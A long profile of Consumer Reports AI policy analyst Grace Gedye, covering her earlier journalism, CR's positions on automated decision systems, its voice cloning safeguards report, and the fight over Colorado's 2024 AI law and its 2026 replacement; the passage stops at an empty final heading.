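# Grace Gedye, AI Policy Analyst at Consumer Reports

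## Education, journalism and the move to Consumer Reports

Grace Gedye is a policy analyst at Consumer Reports (CR), an American consumer organization, where she works on artificial intelligence. Her CR staff page, *Grace Gedye*, lists algorithmic bias, accuracy, independent testing, safety and impersonation among her topics. Before joining CR, she was a journalist for about five years, first at a policy magazine in Washington and then at a nonprofit newsroom in California.

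CR is a nonprofit that tests products and publishes ratings. It began in February 1936 as Consumers Union and now has more than five million members and over 550 staff, according to the encyclopedia entry *Consumer Reports*. It buys the products anonymously from ordinary shops so that manufacturers can't send in unusually good samples, and it refuses traditional advertising. CR also lobbies for consumer protection laws, and Gedye works on that side of the organization, on bills and policy positions.

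Much of her work concerns automated decision systems, software that scores, ranks or recommends people and so makes or shapes decisions about them. Examples include a program that ranks job applicants and a score that leads a landlord to turn down a tenant. Some laws use the term "automated decision-making technology" instead. A decision with a large effect on someone's life, such as one about a job, home, loan, insurance or medical care, is called a "consequential decision". In a position paper that lists Gedye as the contact, *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems* (2025), Consumer Reports says companies should test their systems for bias and accuracy before selling them and periodically afterwards. It also says companies should tell people how the software influences a decision, and people should be able to correct and appeal the result.

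CR would enforce such rules through a private right of action, which lets harmed individuals sue under a law themselves, or else through well-funded state offices. Without a private right of action, a person turned down by a faulty system can complain to a regulator or a state attorney general and hope that the office pursues the complaint. CR argues for private suits in *CR Publishes Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations* on the grounds that regulators and attorneys general have nowhere near enough capacity to police biased algorithms on their own. The common objection is that private suits invite frivolous litigation, and Gedye had to assess a version of that dispute as a reporter in 2022.

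Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can replace many state rules with one national rule, or it can forbid states to act and set no rule of its own. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed a broad ban on state AI rules as part of a budget bill. Consumer Reports opposed the ban, pointing out that it would stop states from enforcing existing laws as well as future ones.

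### The Washington Monthly

Gedye graduated from Pomona College in 2018 with a degree in political science, according to *Gedye '14 at the Washington Monthly*, from her old school, Seattle Academy. She was a research intern at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and then an editorial intern at the *Washington Monthly*, a politics and policy magazine, where she stayed on as an associate editor. Her author page, Washington Monthly's *Grace Gedye*, lists her as an editor from 2018 to 2021.

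According to Seattle Academy, her early work included a profile of Barack Obama's ethics czar and coverage of a record-long government shutdown, felon voting rights in Florida and lab-grown meat. She also edited the magazine's online features. The Atlantic, the Boston Globe and the Los Angeles Times also published her work, according to FutureEd's *Grace Gedye*. Her CR biography also lists antitrust among her subjects, and her *Washington Monthly* page includes an interview with a Minnesota Democrat who, in the magazine's summary, "vows to crack down on concentrated power".

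Her article from those years that is closest to her present job is a long feature from April 2019, *How Congress Got Dumb on Tech and How It Can Get Smart*. In it, Gedye (2019) argued that Congress could no longer judge technical questions for itself, and that this was its own fault. In 1972 it had created its own think tank, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), whose staff worked with outside experts, had their reports peer reviewed and wrote them for nonexperts. In 1995, after Newt Gingrich became Speaker of the House, Congress eliminated the office's funding. Gedye argued that the OTA had paid for itself many times over. When the Carter administration wanted to invest $86 billion in synthetic fuels, the OTA found that they would not be a cost-effective alternative, and Congress took back more than $60 billion. However, that figure comes from a former assistant director of the office,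 and Gedye wrote that the findings persuaded Congress only "in part".

She thought a revived OTA would fix only half of the problem, because somebody in Congress has to read the reports. House committee staffs were about 45 percent smaller in 2015 than in 1993. Travis Moore, who ran a technology fellowship for Congress, looked for people with technical training among its thousands of full-time staffers and found nine. J. C. Cannon, a former Microsoft program manager who spent a year on the staff of a House committee, told Gedye that lobbyists would say something was too hard to do. They resisted, for example, ID numbers for medical devices, which would make it possible to notify patients with a defective heart valve. Staffers who don't know the technology can't answer that objection and may let the bill stall.

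Opponents of the OTA argued that Congress could consult outside groups instead. Gedye reported this argument with little sympathy and countered it by quoting Zach Graves of the Lincoln Network, a conservative technology nonprofit, who said that many outside experts have other motives and that think tanks have donors and ideologies. His point is fair, and it also applies to advocacy organizations, including Consumer Reports, where Gedye now works.

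Two topics in the feature reappear in her later work. She spent one sentence on concern about bias in the algorithms that courts use to assess bail, which are automated decision systems in the sense above. She wrote more about a case of federal preemption. Spam grew from 7 percent of email traffic in 2001 to almost 60 percent by December 2003, and states responded with a patchwork of rules. Congress then passed a law that targeted only one type of spam and preempted stronger efforts in states such as California. Spam rates rose in the following months. Since they had already been climbing steeply for two years, the rise is better evidence that the law didn't work than that it made things worse. Its failure also affected people in states that had tried to do more.

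Two months after the feature appeared, *Congress's Tech Policy Knowledge Gap* (2019), an essay on the same problem, quoted Gedye on lawmakers' old-fashioned habits. The essay ran in Cato Unbound, a journal of the libertarian Cato Institute.

### CalMatters

Gedye moved to CalMatters, a nonprofit news organization in California, in 2021 or soon after, and covered the state's economy. The author pages of stations that republished her, such as KHSU's *Grace Gedye* and KPBS's *Grace Gedye*, include stories on port backlogs, gas taxes, the state's $20 billion of unemployment debt, hidden fees, pay ranges in job postings, and tax-based payments that miss people too poor to have to file a return. She argued for a conclusion in the 2019 feature, but in her CalMatters articles she mostly laid out a dispute and quoted the parties. The articles are therefore better evidence of what she knew about by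 2023 than of her opinions.

Her June 2022 CalMatters report on disability insurance describes how a fraud check affects the people it flags by mistake. California's disability program replaces part of the wages of people who can't work because of illness, injury or pregnancy, and a medical provider has to certify each claim. The state's Employment Development Department normally received 70 new provider registrations a week, but over four weeks in late 2021 it received about 30,000. Suspecting organized fraud, it suspended about 27,000 providers and 345,000 claims, then began verifying identities by email and letter.

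Some of the frozen claims were genuine. Christina Cedillo, a bartender who gave birth in October 2021, stopped receiving payments in December and could find no explanation on the department's website. She estimated that she called 300 to 500 times. The call centers received about 5.7 million calls in January 2022, up from a monthly average of roughly 443,000 between the previous May and October. From November to April, they answered calls from fewer than half of the phone numbers used to call them. A call center analyst told Gedye that nobody could prepare for a surge that large, but Gedye's figures show that about one in five callers never got through even before the surge.

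This story and the 2025 position paper both concern a claimant who loses money to a decision that nobody explains and can't reach anyone to correct it. CR demands an explanation and an appeal for people in that position when software made the decision. Gedye described no algorithm in the story, so it shouldn't be counted as early reporting on AI.

Gedye came to the private right of action through her coverage of sports betting. California's November 2022 ballot included two sports betting measures. Proposition 26, which had the financial backing of about a dozen Native American tribes, would have let tribal casinos and four racetracks take bets in person. Proposition 27, funded by FanDuel, DraftKings and other gaming companies, would have allowed online betting. The campaigns advertised heavily, and CalMatters' *Fact-Checking Ads for California's Sports Betting Propositions* checked their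 claims one at a time. PBS SoCal's *Grace Gedye* lists the article among her stories. One ad promised hundreds of millions of dollars a year to fight homelessness. State analysts had estimated that all new revenue would probably not exceed $500 million and had given no lower estimate, so the promised amount was possible but not certain. Even $300 million would have added only about 4 percent to what California was already spending on homelessness.

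The hardest claim to check was that Proposition 26 would let private lawyers "bury" the tribes' competitors, the licensed cardrooms, in frivolous suits. The measure did let any person or organization sue over illegal gambling, but they first had to ask the state Department of Justice to act. They could sue only if the department did nothing, or if a court dismissed the department's case but allowed it to be filed again. California already used a similar process to enforce its labor laws. The fact-check confirmed that the tribes openly intended to sue the cardrooms, but questioned whether the suits would be frivolous, citing law professor Mary Beth Moylan, who noted that courts can sanction lawyers for meritless cases.

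Both measures lost badly. Gedye's report after the vote, Local News Matters' *After defeat of Propositions 26 and 27* (2022), put the count so far at about 70 percent against Proposition 26 and 83 percent against Proposition 27. The cardrooms, which had opposed Proposition 26 because of its lawsuit clause, were pleased. The result is weak evidence of what voters think of private enforcement, since the measure also covered roulette and dice games, and a spokesman for one of the tribes behind it told Gedye that they had not seriously advertised for it. The episode does show why businesses fight these clauses so hard, since a private right of action can let competitors as well as injured customers sue them.

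CalMatters' *Lawmakers want more social media regulation* (May 2023) covered a bill on social media and young people. Gedye's beat included social media regulation, according to her Consumer Reports biography, but her authorship of this article is unconfirmed. The bill would have barred large platforms from using designs or algorithms that they knew, or should have known, cause users under 18 to develop eating disorders, harm themselves or become addicted to the platform. Public attorneys could have sought up to $250,000 per violation. A company could have protected itself by auditing its features at least quarterly and correcting any problem within 30 days.

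Critics raised two legal objections to the bill. Sophia Cope of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to display, much as it protects a newspaper's layout. She also argued that the bill should be preempted by Section 230, the federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what users post. State Senator Nancy Skinner, who wrote the bill, answered that it held companies liable for their own products and practices. They disagreed about whether a recommendation algorithm can be harmful apart from the posts it recommends. Cope thought it could not, because nobody objects to the same features when they recommend knitting videos.

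Gedye's article on home insurance, republished by KQED in June 2023 as *What California Can Do as Home Insurance Companies Retreat*, is more relevant to how outsiders can check a company's software. State Farm had just stopped selling new home policies in California, and it emerged that Allstate had done the same the year before. One of the four possible responses Gedye described concerned catastrophe models, which insurers wanted to use to set prices. California made insurers justify their rates by past losses, so they could not account for the growing risk of wildfire from climate change, or the difference between a new policy in downtown San Francisco and one in wine country. An industry representative called this old-fashioned. Consumer groups feared that insurers would use the models to justify steep increases and that the mathematics would make the increases hard to challenge. Amy Bach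 of the consumer group United Policyholders called the models "just very sophisticated crystal balls." The firms that build them generally treat them as intellectual property.

The consumer groups had a good point about secrecy, but their point about accuracy was weaker because the existing method was also inaccurate. A deputy insurance commissioner told legislators that historic losses did not fully account for growing wildfire risk or for communities' efforts to reduce it. A model that outsiders could test would have answered much of the groups' objection. Consumer Reports now asks for testing and disclosure from companies whose software makes decisions about individuals.

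### Arrival at Consumer Reports

The insurance story, which KQED ran on June 18, 2023, is the last dated piece of her CalMatters reporting on record. By December 20, Consumer Reports had published an article under her name on the right to opt out, so she joined between those dates. Her CR staff page gives no starting date, and her CalMatters profile, *Grace Gedye*, notes only that she "formerly" covered the economy.

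Her title has barely changed since. In its AI policy recommendations, Consumer Reports gave her title as "Policy Analyst, Artificial Intelligence" and listed her and Justin Brookman, its director of technology policy, as contacts for lawmakers and regulators. In its statement on the House budget bill, it described her as "policy analyst for AI issues".

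## Her subjects at Consumer Reports and the voice cloning report

Consumer Reports has published concrete examples for most of the topics on Gedye's staff page. On bias, its August 2025 position paper describes a program that hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The program was meant to predict who would become sickest, but it actually predicted whose care would cost the most. Patients who get less care than they need cost little, so a program like this can mistake them for healthy people. Independent researchers found that the program was biased against Black patients.

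As an example of inaccuracy, CR cites a program that many hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers found it far less accurate than its seller had claimed and only slightly better than a coin flip. A hiring test gave high scores for English proficiency to someone who answered only in German. Outsiders found the faults in both hospital programs when hospitals were already using them, which also shows why CR wants independent testing.

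Consumer Reports has published more proposals than cases on safety. In its 2024 policy recommendations, it asked for whistleblower protection at AI companies and clearer liability when a company fails to take precautions against malicious use of its product. Gedye studied one such use, impersonation, in a 2025 report on voice cloning software.

### Opting out of automated decisions

Gedye's earliest known article for CR, *What to Know about California's Proposed Rules for Automated Decision-making Tech*, explained in December 2023 the draft rules that the California Privacy Protection Agency (2023) had released the month before. The rules would let people opt out of automated decision-making and find out how a business used it. People could opt out when software helped to decide on credit, insurance or a job, and when a business profiled them in a public place such as a mall or hospital.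 Workers and students could opt out of profiling too, which Gedye thought important because it is hard to change jobs or schools to escape invasive software.

The draft also covered software that only advises a human. Gedye, writing on CR's behalf, supported this. She wrote that people can end up rubber-stamping a machine's recommendation and that human discretion sometimes makes decisions more biased. Also, if a law covers only fully automated decisions, a company can escape it by having an employee click "approve".

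Gedye told readers that California's rules, unlike the many bills that die in a legislature, "are actually going to happen," and they did. She also expected them to protect consumers more than any earlier rules had, but by August 2025 CR was describing them as covering far fewer uses of the technology than Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205.

### What CR asks of companies

CR demands testing because companies don't have to test decision software before selling it. The tests would cover bias, accuracy and compliance with existing laws. Repeat tests after release matter because an employer or hospital may use a program on people unlike those in the original test. In 2024 CR wanted independent third parties to do the testing, under clear standards and with regulators overseeing the auditors. The 2025 paper doesn't specify who would do it. That makes the demand weaker, because sellers could test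 their own software, and the seller of the sepsis program had vouched for its accuracy.

Before a decision, CR wants companies to tell people that software will play a part and how it will assess them. After a refusal, the company should explain its reasons clearly enough for the person to spot a factual mistake, and should suggest steps that would improve the outcome. If a program is too complex for the company to explain in this way, CR says the company shouldn't use it for consequential decisions. This is probably the most demanding item on the list, because it would rule out an opaque program even if it made fewer mistakes than a simpler one. The best argument for it is that people need to be able to see a mistake in order to contest it.

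The right to correct data deals with ordinary factual errors. Would-be tenants have sued the makers of screening software, including RentGrow and CoreLogic, after the software confused them with people with criminal convictions who had similar names, according to Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions*. Federal law already lets people correct their credit reports, but it doesn't cover many other situations in which a business relies on wrong information. An appeal is useful when the data is accurate but the decision is bad. The hospital program, for example, could have ranked patients badly even with accurate data on all of them.

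CR argues that secrecy makes even existing consumer, civil rights and labor laws hard to apply to this software. In 2024 it asked for both more money for regulators and a private right of action. In the 2025 paper it would accept either, so legislators could support CR's position without allowing private suits.

### The May 2024 survey

NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,022 American adults for Consumer Reports in May 2024. In the Consumer Reports press release *Many Americans concerned about AI, algorithms*, Gedye said most Americans were uncomfortable with AI in high-stakes decisions about their lives.

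The survey described several uses of AI and asked people how comfortable they would be with each. The least popular was a program that grades video job interviews. Forty-five percent would be "very uncomfortable" with it, and only 17 percent would be at all comfortable. EFF, the digital rights group, put the total share of uncomfortable respondents at 72 percent. Thirty-nine percent would be very uncomfortable with programs that decide whether someone qualifies for a loan, and the same share with programs that screen tenants. About a third would be very uncomfortable with facial recognition in video surveillance, and a similar share with hospitals using AI to help with diagnosis and treatment. Seventy-two percent of women and 56 percent of men were uncomfortable with the hospital use. Those figures must include people who were only "somewhat" uncomfortable, although Consumer Reports introduced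 them as differences among the "very uncomfortable".

CR then asked people to imagine that an AI program or algorithm had determined whether they would get an interview for a job they had applied for. Eighty-three percent, including at least 75 percent of every demographic and political group, said they would want to know specifically what information about them the program used. Ninety-one percent said they would want a way to correct that information if some of it was wrong.

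The last figure is less informative than it looks, because few people would turn down a free chance to fix a mistake about themselves. The answers about comfort are better evidence. Respondents didn't reject every use of AI. When CR asked about companies using it to choose which products to offer people, 34 percent thought this at least somewhat good, 32 percent thought it at least somewhat bad, and about a third were unsure. They were much more hostile to personalized pricing, which 47 percent strongly opposed and 7 percent supported. However, discomfort with a program that grades interviews doesn't mean people would trust a human interviewer more.

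### The voice cloning test

Gedye's report on voice cloning, which CR published on March 10, 2025, is closer to the product testing CR is known for. Voice cloning software generates new speech in a person's voice from a recording that is sometimes only a few seconds long. Publishers use it to narrate audiobooks, and it can give a voice to people who can no longer speak. Scammers also use it, for example to phone a grandparent in the voice of a grandchild who supposedly needs money in an emergency.

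In February 2024, CR asked consumers about their experiences with impersonation calls and received hundreds of accounts. In comments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, Consumer Reports (2024) noted that people had reported 853,935 imposter scams in 2023, with losses of $2.7 billion. The FTC has no specific data on how many of those scams involved a cloned voice, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). The totals therefore cover a type of crime that cloning could make worse, but they don't measure the harm cloning has done.

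The report covered Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* describes the method. The researchers tried to clone a CR employee's voice from existing recordings, much as a scammer might use a video from social media. They noted what personal details and payment each company asked for, and whether it had any technical way to confirm that the speaker had consented. They also read the companies' privacy policies and sent them questions.

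ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required the researchers to tick a box or similarly declare that they had the legal right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript required a recorded statement of consent, and Resemble AI required audio recorded in real time for a user's first clone. These two safeguards were better but still imperfect. According to an NBC News story carried by NBC Miami, five of the six companies had safeguards that were easy to bypass.

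Gedye judged that the four companies with a checkbox lacked meaningful safeguards because they could not tell whether the user's declaration was true. Users could also easily stay anonymous, since Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for only a name and an email address to open an account. A custom clone cost $5 at ElevenLabs and $1 at Resemble AI, and the other four companies charged nothing.

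Gedye also objected to some of the marketing. PlayHT had listed "pranks" in a blog post as a use for its voice tools, and Speechify had suggested prank phone calls. A prank call in someone else's voice is harmless compared with fraud, but it still deceives the person who answers.

The researchers found that some companies reserved the right to train their AI on customers' voice data or to share it with others. Some companies described more protective practices in their answers to CR than in their privacy policies, and CR had to take those answers on trust. Six companies are too few to support conclusions about the whole industry.

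Gedye's main recommendation to companies was to make the speaker record a unique consent statement. A scammer is unlikely to find a recording of the victim reading out that exact statement. She also recommended that companies:

- collect credit card details and verify who their customers are, so that investigators can trace misuse
- watermark the audio they generate and provide tools to detect it
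- block harmful content, such as a typical scam script
- consider having staff supervise the cloning instead of selling a do-it-yourself product
- collect as little data as possible, and train their AI only on voices whose owners have consented.

Identity checks are in tension with minimal data collection. A company can do both if it uses the identity data only to prevent fraud, but Gedye was asking companies with loose privacy policies to hold more information about their customers. Consent statements are also a problem for people who have already lost the ability to speak. They can't record one, and would need another way to show that the voice in an old recording is theirs. Supervised cloning could deal with such cases.

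Gedye summarized the overall finding in a statement quoted in *4 Out of 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Fail to Protect* (Ticong, 2025). She said there are basic steps that make it harder to clone a voice without the speaker's knowledge, "but some companies aren't taking them."

### Section 5 and the open-source objection

The report also asked state attorneys general to bring cases under consumer protection law and suggested that legislators ban cloning products without basic safeguards. But Gedye doubts regulators need to wait for a new law. She told Thomas Claburn of The Register, a technology news site, that there was "a good argument" that some of the companies were already violating various state laws and Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

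Under the FTC's test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The injury here is the money people lose to scams. It is hard to avoid, because the person whose voice a scammer clones may never have heard of the company, and the person who answers the phone often can't tell the voice is fake. CR cited a Berkeley study in which people detected fake voices only 60 percent of the time, according to BGR's *AI Voice Cloning Apps Should Terrify You*. The software has benefits, but most of them would remain if companies checked for the speaker's consent.

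It is harder to explain why a company should answer for a crime that one of its customers commits. CR had addressed this in its 2024 comments to the FTC, which argued that companies should take reasonable steps to prevent harm that could arise from the use of their products. The comments pointed to nineteen years of FTC decisions that make companies protect consumers' data from criminals. The comparison is imperfect, because a company that suffers a data breach was holding the victims' information, while the victim of a cloned voice may have no connection to the company that cloned it. CR also cited a closer precedent, the FTC's actions against platforms that failed to deal with fraud by third parties. The prank marketing also helps Gedye's case, since a company that advertises impersonation can't easily call it unforeseeable.

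Anyone can download open-source cloning software and run it without dealing with a company, so safeguards at six companies might inconvenience honest customers and leave criminals unaffected. Gedye acknowledged to Claburn that open-source software complicates matters, but said it was still worthwhile to try to get American companies to protect consumers better.

I think her modest reply is right for casual misuse. Commercial services are often "very easy to use", as Rahul Sood of the fraud detection company Pindrop told Axios, and some people who would misuse them won't bother to install something else. In 2024, for example, Baltimore police arrested a former high school athletic director for allegedly using cloning software to make it sound as if the principal had made racist remarks. A consent check might prevent a one-off misuse like that, but it would do much less against an organized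 gang, and less still as the free tools get easier to use.

### Responses and later changes

Several companies defended their practices when CR questioned them in November 2024, and others didn't reply. BGR reported that some said they watermarked recordings or used a database of deepfakes. A watermark can help an investigator who has a copy of the audio, but it does little to help a frightened parent on the phone. A Resemble AI spokesperson told NBC News that the company had "implemented robust safeguards". The other five companies did not immediately respond to Claburn.

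Speechify had changed its process by July 2026, when the Consumer Federation of America, another advocacy group, complained about the company to the FTC and state attorneys general. Speechify now showed users a script to read aloud as well as a checkbox, and its Studio service included cloning only in paid plans. The group's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared, alleged that these measures were still easy to evade and that Speechify was violating Section 5, the same legal theory Gedye had put forward sixteen months earlier. This remains an allegation in an advocacy document, though the people who wrote it tested the product themselves.

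Federal rules moved more slowly. In 2024 the FTC banned impersonating governments and businesses, then proposed extending the ban to cover impersonating individuals. Claburn found no further progress by March 2025. That month CR started a petition, *Let's stop the artificial intelligence scams!* (2025), which pointed out that no federal law specifically prohibits faking a person's voice without consent. More than 75,000 people had signed by the time CR delivered it that summer. CR's announcement, *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, asked the FTC to resume work on the rule and to use Section 5 against companies that facilitate voice cloning scams. Gedye said that the scams could also threaten national security, citing a recent impersonation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

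She had told Claburn in March that states were more likely to act than the federal government, given the administration's efforts to eliminate consumer protection agencies. "Most of what I do is work on state-level AI policy," she said. Tennessee, Pennsylvania and Washington have passed laws in recent years that cover unauthorized AI impersonation, and the Consumer Federation of America cited all three states' laws against Speechify.

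## Colorado's AI law, from passage to replacement

On May 17, 2024, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, the first broad state law on AI in consequential decisions. Two years later, before the law took effect, he signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189. Gedye welcomed the first law, though she and CR wanted it strengthened. She then served on the official task force that tried to agree on changes.

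### What SB 24-205 required

The law assigned duties to companies that build AI systems, called developers, and companies that use them on consumers or workers, called deployers. It covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in decisions about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, according to Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado's AI law*.

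Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or effects that result from the use of an automated system. According to the bill summary in Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a court would presume that a developer had used reasonable care if the developer followed specified provisions of the law, and the other side would have to prove otherwise.

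Developers also had to publish basic information, give documentation to their customers, and warn those customers and the state attorney general about foreseeable risks of discrimination. Deployers had to manage the risks and carry out impact assessments, documented checks of a system's purpose, data, accuracy and risk of bias. They had to tell people about the AI, explain decisions, and let people correct wrong information and appeal. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the attorney general could seek up to $20,000 per violation.

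In the Consumer Reports release on the signing, Gedye praised Colorado for standing firm against tech lobbyists. "Consumers shouldn't be guinea pigs for tech companies' unbridled experimentation," she said. But she called the law a "floor of protections" and expected it to shed "a bit of light" on these decisions only "if strengthened".

In the same release, CR listed its own objections to the law. The law exempted AI that performs a "narrow procedural task" but didn't define the phrase, so an employer might argue that screening out résumés was one. Companies could withhold crucial information, even evidence of discrimination, by calling it a trade secret. CR also wanted stronger enforcement. In testimony to the US Senate, Brookman (2025) cited Gedye as the release's author, so she probably wrote the list, though it gives the organization's views.

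### The task force

Polis had reservations about the law and signed it on the understanding that a task force would work on improvements. In a letter dated August 3, 2024, Colorado House Speaker McCluskie (2024) appointed Gedye to a seat for "an organization that advocates for consumers and the First Amendment". The task force's 26 members included legislators, academics, company representatives and advocates. Gedye's term formally runs until September 2027, but the group held its last hearing in January 2025.

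Gedye presented to the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force on December 20, 2024, alongside Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. Three business groups had a panel the same day. The task force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists her presentation but not its content, and it doesn't attribute positions to individual members.

That fall, CR, labor unions, and civil rights and privacy groups sent legislators and the task force a letter that is the best guide to what she was probably defending. According to the summary in Consumer Reports (2024), the groups wanted to keep the broad definition of covered systems, the impact assessments, the explanations and appeals, and the attorney general's power to write rules. They also wanted to ban the sale or use of discriminatory systems, require tests of whether systems work, remove exemptions,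 and let consumers and local district attorneys go to court. Because the letter was a joint one, Gedye may not have given every demand the same weight.

In February 2025 the task force reported apparent consensus on only a "handful of relatively minor" changes, which it didn't identify. It thought agreement could be reached on the list of consequential decisions and the timing of impact assessments. It reported firm disagreement on most of the provisions that determined how much the law would do.

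### The main disagreements

The definition of "substantial factor" decided which software the law covered. The coalition wanted a broad definition because a narrow one is easy to evade, for example through the rubber-stamping Gedye had warned about in California. Businesses made their case most clearly in 2026, when they objected to a similar term in the replacement law. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that a trained reviewer can reach the same conclusion as the software for independent reasons. That does happen, but an outsider can't distinguish it from rubber-stamping by looking at the result.

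Task force members couldn't agree whether to keep the duty of care. A duty of reasonable care excuses a company that took sensible precautions but still sold a biased product, which the coalition's proposed ban would not do. The coalition also objected to presumptions and defenses that let companies "escape accountability". Companies feared liability for things they couldn't control, and they also disagreed with one another. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer, said a 2025 bill failed partly because developers and deployers couldn't agree who was responsible for a model's use after its release, according to Andrews (2025), in *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*.

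The law exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from some requirements. Byte Back reported that at the task force's final hearing, some members wanted to extend the exemption to small developers, while others said this would undermine accountability. Representative Brianna Titone, the vice chair, thought a company's impact mattered more than its size, since a tiny startup can have millions of users. Another member suggested exempting nobody and scaling some requirements to company size. That seems the best of these ideas, because paperwork costs a small firm proportionally more, but an applicant it rejects loses as much as one rejected by a large firm.

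The argument over trade secrets was sharper. Industry representatives said disclosures could expose proprietary information to competitors and foreign adversaries, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Public interest members answered that they wanted enough information to check compliance, not to give secrets to competitors. A regulator can check a system confidentially, which would meet much of the industry's concern, but a rejected applicant also needs some of the information.

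The coalition wanted people to be able to appeal to a human decision-maker. Some companies and educational institutions warned that unlimited appeals would tie up most of their staff, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). Employers reject most applicants for a popular job, and each of them could appeal, so the warning may be less exaggerated than it sounds.

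The coalition wanted the attorney general to keep the power to interpret and clarify the law through rulemaking. The risk for businesses is that rules can add obligations that legislators never voted for, and Crenshaw later made that complaint about Colorado's draft rules. Task force members also disagreed about a "cure period", which would give companies time to fix a violation before the attorney general acted.

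### The special session and the delay

Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the law and chaired the task force, tried to revise it in spring 2025 but killed his own bill when few participants backed it. Polis then put the law on the agenda of an August special session, which he had called mainly to close a budget gap.

Before the session, CR, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Colorado AFL-CIO and the legal nonprofit Towards Justice sent legislators a joint brief opposing any delay or substantial change to the law. They accused large tech companies and venture capital groups of having "moved the goalposts" in negotiations and said a delay would reward them. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce wanted a delay to allow broader consensus. Its president, Loren Furman, admitted to Andrews that the law's opponents had not yet agreed on what to change. Stauss predicted that civil society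 groups would give up the right to appeal and accept a weaker duty of care.

A deal seemed close on the night of Sunday, August 24, but collapsed by Monday morning. The dispute was about liability, particularly a proposal to make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, which generally lets a claimant recover full damages from either one. Legislators instead delayed the law's start date from February to June 30, 2026, by 48 votes to 14 in the House and 29 to 3 in the Senate. Titone withdrew her name from the bill and blamed "big tech companies" for refusing to compromise. CR's side failed to stop the delay but kept the law's text unchanged for another year.

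### The working group and the lawsuit

In October 2025 Polis convened a new working group, which met in private. On March 17, 2026, he announced that the group had unanimously agreed on a framework. Titone told The Colorado Sun (2026) that the yes votes came with "many caveats".

It is unclear whether Gedye or CR took part. News accounts name Furman and the Colorado Technology Association as participants and mention civil rights and labor groups. They don't mention CR, but they also don't give a full list. The unanimous vote therefore can't be counted as CR's approval, and CR has made no known public statement on the law that followed.

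Elon Musk's company xAI also challenged the 2024 law in court on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the case, alleging a violation of the Equal Protection Clause, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026). On April 27, 2026, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law, McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) reports. Attorney General Phil Weiser had agreed that month to suspend enforcement, according to News From The States' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law*, so the order is weak evidence that the law was unconstitutional. xAI's case was still pending in May and could also have delayed the replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

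Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. Rodriguez said the bill was "98%" aligned with the working group's proposal, according to PYMNTS (2026). At the signing, he described himself as "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" with his earlier law, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The new law eliminates the risk management programs, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) explains. It leaves mostly disclosures and rights for individuals.

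### One rejected applicant under both laws

Suppose a Colorado employer uses a program to score job applications and rejects someone with a low score. The 2024 law would have required the employer to tell the applicant about the program and its purpose. The law that replaced it, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), also requires a clear notice before the employer uses the program, but a prominent link on the application page is enough.

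The 2024 law entitled a rejected job applicant to the principal reasons for the decision. Under the replacement, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask for the software's name and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The new statute doesn't expressly require reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which the attorney general proposed in August, would require them again. An employer could not just cite its "internal standards". It would have to disclose any score it relied on and the data behind that score. If the software had inferred the applicant's socioeconomic status from past jobs and location, the employer would have to say so.

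Both laws let the applicant correct wrong personal data. The new law excludes opinions, predictions and scores, so the applicant could fix a mistaken criminal record but not demand a better score when the underlying facts are right.

Only human review could help in that case. The 2024 law let the applicant appeal to a person. The new law offers review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with thousands of applicants may say that reviewing their cases isn't. When review does take place, the standard is good. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the software's output. The proposed rules would also bar the reviewer from using automated decision software to help, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*.

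If the employer ignores these requirements, the applicant can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under the new law. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can still be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The applicant can still sue the employer for discrimination under older state laws, and can also sue the developer if the employer used the software as intended. The two companies would share fault according to their responsibility, and neither could use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination.

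Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the new law has no exemption based on company size. The 2024 law exempted small deployers from impact assessments and some other duties, but they still owed individuals notices, explanations, corrections and appeals. Removing the exemption therefore gives applicants to small companies no new rights.

### The fight over the rules
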